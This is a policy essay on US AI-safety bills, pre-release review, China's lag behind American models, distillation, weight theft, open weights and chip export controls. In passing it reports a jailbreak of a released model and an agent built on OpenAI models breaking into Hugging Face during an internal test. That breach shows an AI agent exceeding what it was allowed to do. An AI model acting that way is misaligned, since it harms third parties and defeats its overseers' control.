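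The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of that version, defines catastrophic risk partly by scale. A model must be likely enough to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, objected that the bill still let developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat, and that it would override state laws at once, years before the new system of private assessors was ready. Trahan's November revision would keep the stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).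 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the July bill, has not formally joined the revision.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would normally require developers to wait for approval before releasing an advanced model, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over companies' internal work. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models did unintended things to third parties.

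Fable 5 is a useful test case for all three. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the jailbreak fell far short of that if Anthropic's account was right. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before its June launch. It might well have been approved, because the jailbreak came to light only after the launch and a government reviewer with 30 days could easily have missed it.

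Review before release therefore needs a power to act afterwards. The SAFE AI Act includes one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill doesn't cover structured tests or systems that a company hasn't offered to others.

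### Appeals and strategic aims

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", but their announcement gives no details of what a company could appeal or to whom. Hashim and colleagues do not compare the bills on this point. The June order was hard to challenge because export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company blocked under any of the three bills would therefore probably have a better chance in court than Anthropic had in June, unless the final text removed the right to challenge a decision. But winning in court after six months would be of little use to a developer whose rivals had caught up by then.

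A rival House bill would limit how long a review can delay a release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, even mistaken ones, before deployment, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

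Giving the job to the NSA would also make strategic aims much more likely to influence the decision. The three Commerce bills are mainly about danger. The July FRONTIER text is based on deaths and damage, and Jacobs lists national security among several concerns, including public safety and critical infrastructure. As both their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would let officials hold a model back so that the government could use it first. Unlike the June export order, a block on release would also apply to Americans.

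The government could still use testing for strategic purposes. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside companies, where they would learn what a new model can do before its customers and most of its staff. Unless the law restricts what they may share, they could pass this information to the intelligence agencies. Independent testers would give the government less advance knowledge, but Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is reasonable for hacking and weapons tests, since some of the relevant knowledge is classified. Congress could address this by letting cleared officials run those tests and barring them from using the model for anything else.

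Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases, and said so even while objecting to the June order. On 30 November Amodei published a fuller outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it includes independent testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and government authority to block models judged unsafe. Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Large developers can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, which makes the details worth examining but doesn't make the proposal wrong. Representative Greg Casar thinks the proposal is too weak and wants to ban AI that humans cannot control.

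None of the bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the bills will be hard to pass, partly because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, routine testing might not begin until the middle of 2028.

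## How long a state can keep a lead: open weights, distillation and theft

A government that blocks a model's release or bars foreigners from using it gains time until a rival gets an equally good model some other way. The argument for state control depends on that delay being long enough to matter.

A country's lead in an ability lasts from when it first has a model with that ability until a rival has an equal one. The rival can train its own model, which is slow but leaves it with the know-how to build the next one. If somebody publishes the weights of an equal model, the rival can download it the same day. The rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on the original's answers, but this requires access to those answers and copies only part of the ability. Stealing the weights gives the rival the whole model at once, but little of the know-how.

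An order that bars foreigners from using a model hinders distillation, provided the distillers can't pass as Americans. Guarding the weights prevents theft. Neither measure slows a rival's own research. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so publishing them doesn't help China catch up with the United States, but it does spread their capabilities to everyone else, including criminals and smaller states.

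### How far behind the Chinese models are

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from school examinations. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

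$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A statistical fit finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain the results. On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

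DeepSeek's model performed as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In mathematics, where the leading models all score above 90%, DeepSeek's model was close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, but can't easily do either with a test it has never seen.

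CAISI has a stake in the result, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess international competition, according to NIST, its parent agency. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which DeepSeek did well.

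*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers a partial check. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also ran simulated attacks on a company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines AISI's results with CAISI's on DeepSeek and on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

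| Chinese model | What the testers measured | Nearest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks and short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

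Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking, so open models have been catching up in that area. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

Rankings can give a more flattering picture. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a website that users see). It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for overall intelligence that month. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models.

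Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the network attack it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

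Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, on 14 August. CAISI's combined results put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months for the same model and warns that the gap may grow to nine. Estimates for this one model range from four to seven months, so a change of a month or two between reports may only reflect different tests.

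*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at around 3%, the smallest on record. That can be true even if China is months behind, because all good models get similar scores on tests that are easy for them. China's GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a graduate-level science test, close to the 96% scored by the American model GPT-5.5, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

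### What the comparisons miss

CAISI's charts mostly track models that companies have released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company announced it on 7 April. If GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking, the American lead was about four months counting from April, or over five and a half months counting from February. Z.ai must also have had its model for some time before August, so the gap between the two laboratories could be longer or shorter than either figure.

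The testers also ran the American models without their providers' outer safeguards, to measure the most the models could do, but an ordinary criminal with a subscription would face those safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. An open model four months behind the frontier could therefore be more useful to that criminal than the frontier model.

A model's score also doesn't show how many copies a country can run. AISI puts the cost of one full attempt at the network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though each would usually get less far. China's shortage of advanced chips limits how widely it can run its own models.

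### From months to ability

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. A country that is $m$ months ahead on this trend can handle tasks longer by a factor of

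$$2^{m/3.6}.$$

| Lead | Factor | Rival's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours | Factor if doubling took 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours | 2.2 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 |

These factors depend on the assumptions that both countries are on the same trend and that a model eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks is also eight months behind on METR's tasks. The first assumption could fail if better models speed up the research that produces their successors, because the leader would then pull away. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already accelerate their research.

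A lead can shrink in months while the gap in ability stays the same. At the current pace, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 2.2 times as long, the same factor an eight-month lead would give if task length doubled every seven months. But this factor measures only task length. A spy agency whose model can work alone for 27 hours isn't three times as powerful as one whose model can manage 8.5. The extra hours may let it do one particular thing the other can't, or they may make no difference.

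### The dispute over distillation

American officials attribute part of China's progress to copying. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, the White House complained of "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". It acknowledged that the copies don't match the original's full performance, but said distillation lets foreign developers release cheap products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation, The Korea Times reports. Ahmed reports that Chinese laboratories deny it.

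Outsiders can't easily tell whether one model was distilled from another, because the best evidence would be the provider's own record of who asked its model what. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A resemblance between models is weak evidence of distillation, because any developer that trains on web pages will pick up some of the many answers from American models posted there. If the suggestion is true, the copying was far from complete, since GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's set of hacking challenges, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and about 70% for GPT-5.5.

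Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers can do more than copy. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports a private test in which GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. But this was a single test that outsiders can't repeat. GLM-5.3 is more persuasive evidence because it nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai could have learned from other American models, but it would have had trouble distilling Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

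The companies responded with technical defences. Fable 5 launched with classifiers to detect distillation, and Anthropic added further protections in October. Such defences can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a provider can't prevent it entirely while selling its model's answers worldwide.

The US government has mostly made threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", according to Lawfare. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare also reports that over 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions might deter the next distillation campaign, but people who have already downloaded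 a model would still have it.

### Stolen weights

Public rankings wouldn't reveal a theft, because a state that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to run it in secret. The measured gap covers only the models that Chinese companies release, so it leaves out any that Chinese intelligence may have.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was not enforced, would have set federal security standards for model weights. Companies could have kept the most advanced weights abroad only in data centres that met strict requirements for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chain, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

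The value of guarding the weights depends on how long the lead would last anyway. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of success at the end of each month, and a rival would catch up by its own work after $n$ months. The expected lead in months is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.95^k = \frac{1 - 0.95^n}{0.05}.$$

If the rival needs 24 months to catch up without stealing, the risk of theft shortens the expected lead by ten months, to about 14. If the rival needs only six months, the risk shortens the expected lead by less than a month, to 5.3. Theft therefore does less damage when rivals are close behind. This doesn't apply to a spy who stays inside the company and copies every new model as it appears, because the leading country would never have much of a lead.

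### Open weights and the remaining chokepoints

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025) and closed models weaker than the best open one (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). A strong enough open model from China would therefore have freed some closed American models from control. This was sensible, because there is no point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

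Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. These could include the chips and cloud services a developer needs to train a model. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, for example, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer based outside a listed group of countries wanted help training a model advanced enough to fall under the rule's controls on model weights. Controls on training could delay an open model's release, after which it would be too late to restrict downloads.

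A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This resembled Project Glasswing but was much shorter, and anyone could download the model afterward.

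The US position on open models has shifted. In August 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that America should offer the best open models for others to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025). A year later, US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Beijing gives equal weight to openness and security and has yet to decide how to balance them. China's October draft would exempt technology that is already public from the export controls, EconoTimes reports.

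Open weights let users run a model on private machines without sending data to its maker, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) weighs the benefits of open weights against the loss of safeguards and of the ability to recall a model. Just Security argues that closing down American open-weight work probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This argument is convincing for American models that are no better than the Chinese ones already available. It doesn't apply to a model like Mythos Preview in April, when releasing its weights would have given every rival an ability that none of them could download elsewhere.

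Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, which would erode the lead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are worth the extra money, and that if they aren't, losing those customers is ordinary competition. That reply holds for the market but not entirely for the state, which may want a lead that customers won't pay for. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop on price, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole market.

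### What a few months are worth

Some critics conclude that controls are pointless if rivals are only months behind. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denial keeps the United States ahead. The opposing view is that a few months matter more when models improve this quickly. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download models with the same abilities and no safeguards.

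How much a short lead matters depends on what the leader does with it. A software maker with a four-month lead can find and patch flaws, and the patches keep working after attackers catch up. An intelligence agency can break into a network during those months and may stay there for years. A few months matter much less for economic power, because companies adopt AI slowly.

A control on access is worth only the months it adds to the United States' lead over China, since some lead would exist without any restrictions. The June export order lasted 18 days. Even if it had delayed Chinese developers by the full 18 days, that would have been worth a factor of only 1.12 on METR's trend, while hospitals and companies in allied countries lost the model overnight. If distillation saves a Chinese developer two months, stopping it completely would be worth a factor of about 1.5. That would justify considerable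 effort by providers, who can pursue distillers without cutting off all foreign users.

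## Computing power as a point of control

A rival that cannot use, download or steal an American model can still train its own, but it needs chips to do so. Controls on compute are therefore the main way the United States can slow China's own research as well as its copying of American models.

Chips, unlike model weights, are easy to detect, count and withhold, and few companies make the best ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government can therefore use chips to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence who can build it. The performance of separate chips can also be added together, so a rule can set a numerical limit.

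### Chokepoints from design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but does not make them. TSMC in Taiwan prints them onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to it and supply it with data. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The finished chips go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

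The United States restricts exports at foreign chokepoints in the chip supply chain partly through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology. Otherwise, it depends on persuading the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to cooperate.

Cutting off access to chipmaking tools has a longer-lasting effect than cutting off access to chips. A company that cannot buy the newest chips may smuggle them in or use weaker ones, but a country that cannot buy EUV lithography machines has to learn to build them. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to manage that until after 2030. Until then, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

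### How many chips a training run takes

Both the American rule of January 2025 and China's draft of October 2026 set a threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. Take a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 at the precision often used in training. Suppose it achieves 40% of that speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes

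$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days},$$

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The table shows how the answer changes with Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, and with better algorithms. It assumes that the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months.

| Training a model of the same ability | Chip-days | Chips for 100 days |
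|---|---|---|
| H100s, today's algorithms | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| B200s, today's algorithms | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| H100s, algorithms two years on | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| B200s, algorithms two years on | 160,000 | 1,600 |

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. After two years, a developer could build a model as capable as today's with $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and a rule set at $10^{26}$ would not cover it. A regulator concerned about a particular dangerous ability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. Larger data centres also make the threshold easier to exceed. Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in September 2024, had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s and would have needed 29 days for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Colossus 2, the largest two years later, has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million and would need two and a half days. Epoch AI finds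 that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a regulator who wants to cover only frontier models has to keep raising the threshold.

### From the 2022 ban to licensed sales

The US controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then sold China versions of its chips with slower connections between them, which kept them within the limits. A year later BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance density, which measures processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*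 (2023).

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided the world into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could have bought chips without limit, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would have received a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,832, so the allocation was worth about 50,000 H100s. A middle-tier country that put them all into one cluster could have completed the $10^{26}$ run in 58 days.

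Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that when the Trump administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers in May 2025, it kept the older controls on China and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules.

The US government then moved towards allowing chip sales to China for a fee. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold there. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. It required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before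 it left the United States, the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The 25% payment adds nothing to security, because it doesn't change which models an H200 can train. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Supporters of the policy say it keeps Chinese developers on American hardware instead of Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that this benefit doesn't justify the exports, because three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under the licences and tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

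### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could use better chips than the H200 by renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). US authorities have investigated whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but returned within two weeks.

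The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule that took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, an unusual admission for an agency to make about its own regulation. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

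#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The main part of the rule concerns who uses a chip after it leaves the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will use the chips to provide significant compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

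"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. By National Law Review's conversion, a data centre passes that limit with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s. The rule's instructions to existing data centres also use the word without defining it, but WilmerHale thinks BIS means the same figure.

The limit is low for training. A Chinese developer renting 757 H100s, one below the limit, could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. At that rate, the $10^{26}$ FLOP run would take more than ten years. Training a model the size of China's largest to date, which requires about a fifth of that compute, would take around two years. The developer could still use the chips to adapt an existing model or serve one to customers.

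A Chinese company could also try to rent 700 chips from each of ten operators. BIS counts "linked" data centres as one, including sites linked only digitally to share work, but unlinked sites each get their own limit. The rule therefore restricts Chinese companies' training much more than their inference, because customers' questions are easy to split between sites, while a split training run would be slow because its chips have to exchange data constantly.

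Sellers have to learn who their customers' customers are. BIS expects them to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its clients, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without such customer checks, the US government cannot know how China uses compute.

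The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a Malaysian data centre bought chips for local companies and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer above the limit, it needs a licence, even though no chips move. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule excludes compute used only by commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to display, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies must file with BIS to use this exclusion.

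The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese developer could therefore find it easier to rent a large cluster in Ohio than in Malaysia, though American authorities can at least inspect the one in Ohio.

#### Five countries and the exemption for US firms

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and it may add more countries. It will judge each application partly on how well the destination country enforces export controls and works with BIS.

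Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need this licence as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the chips and where they went. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in a Malaysian data centre without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption makes some sense, since BIS can punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one, but it also favours American companies in a growing market.

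The exemption does not cover the data-centre control. WilmerHale finds no exception in the final text for American-run data centres that block users in embargoed countries, although, according to The Tech Portal, The Information had reported before the rule came out that there would be one. The American company in Malaysia can import its chips freely, but it still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

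#### The legal basis

Remote access to chips raises some of the same legal questions as remote access to models, but the November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic. This is because a chip in Malaysia is clearly a controlled item that was shipped from one country to another, and the regulations already treat a change in its use within a foreign country as a "transfer".

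BIS has a weaker case when it says that some of these rentals were already illegal. It reads a 2023 rule as having required a licence whenever a Chinese company was to use more than half of a foreign data centre's compute, even remotely, and says that companies that broke the rule should now report themselves. Many had understood the law differently. BIS's own earlier advice supported their reading, as did the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, who told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access.

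### What the controls have done to China's compute

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that inferred the power supply and then the number of chips. It also checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The estimate is good evidence that outsiders can detect compute, but it is less certain about the chips inside because satellites can't see them.

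The 7% figure can be misleading, because 81,000 H100s could complete the $10^{26}$ run in 36 days. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, since its software uses them less efficiently. Horinger only reached this size in August 2026, so the lack of a Chinese model above $10^{26}$ FLOP by October is weak evidence of what can be trained there. China's shortage matters more for running many large experiments at once and for serving models to millions of people.

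The national figures are better evidence that the controls work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main constraint at present is memory. If it could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute and more than eight times Horinger's capacity. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

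Chinese developers get still more compute by renting it abroad. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington policy institute, estimates that China has remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign compute in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would be nearly a third of the 8.8 million it forecasts for China in total. If these numbers are right and BIS enforces the November rule strictly, the rule could deprive Chinese developers of more compute than Huawei makes in a year. However, they anticipated the rule and tried to reserve capacity abroad beforehand.

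Whether the controls have held back China's best models is much less clear. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer with a sixteenth as much compute would need four halvings, or 32 months, to catch up through better algorithms alone. The institute thinks distillation partly explains why the actual lag is shorter. Chinese developers also learn from published research, and a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that directly.

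### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The general argument is that Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and those sales pay for Huawei to improve its chips and the software to run them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by three quarters to early 2027. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. When a leading developer adapts its software to Huawei's chips, others can switch more easily. But DeepSeek was referring to answering users' questions, which is less demanding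 than training a frontier model.

Huawei's growth has also relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Half of its planned output for 2026 uses slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

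Bans on chip sales give Huawei customers, but controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many good chips it can make for them. The claim that controls help Chinese chipmaking is therefore strongest against a policy that bans chip sales but neglects chipmaking tools. It may also become more convincing after 2030, if China can make its own EUV machines and still has an industry built around Huawei.

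### Controlling chips or controlling models

| | Controls on chips | Controls on access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow: chips already installed keep working | Within hours, as in June 2026 |
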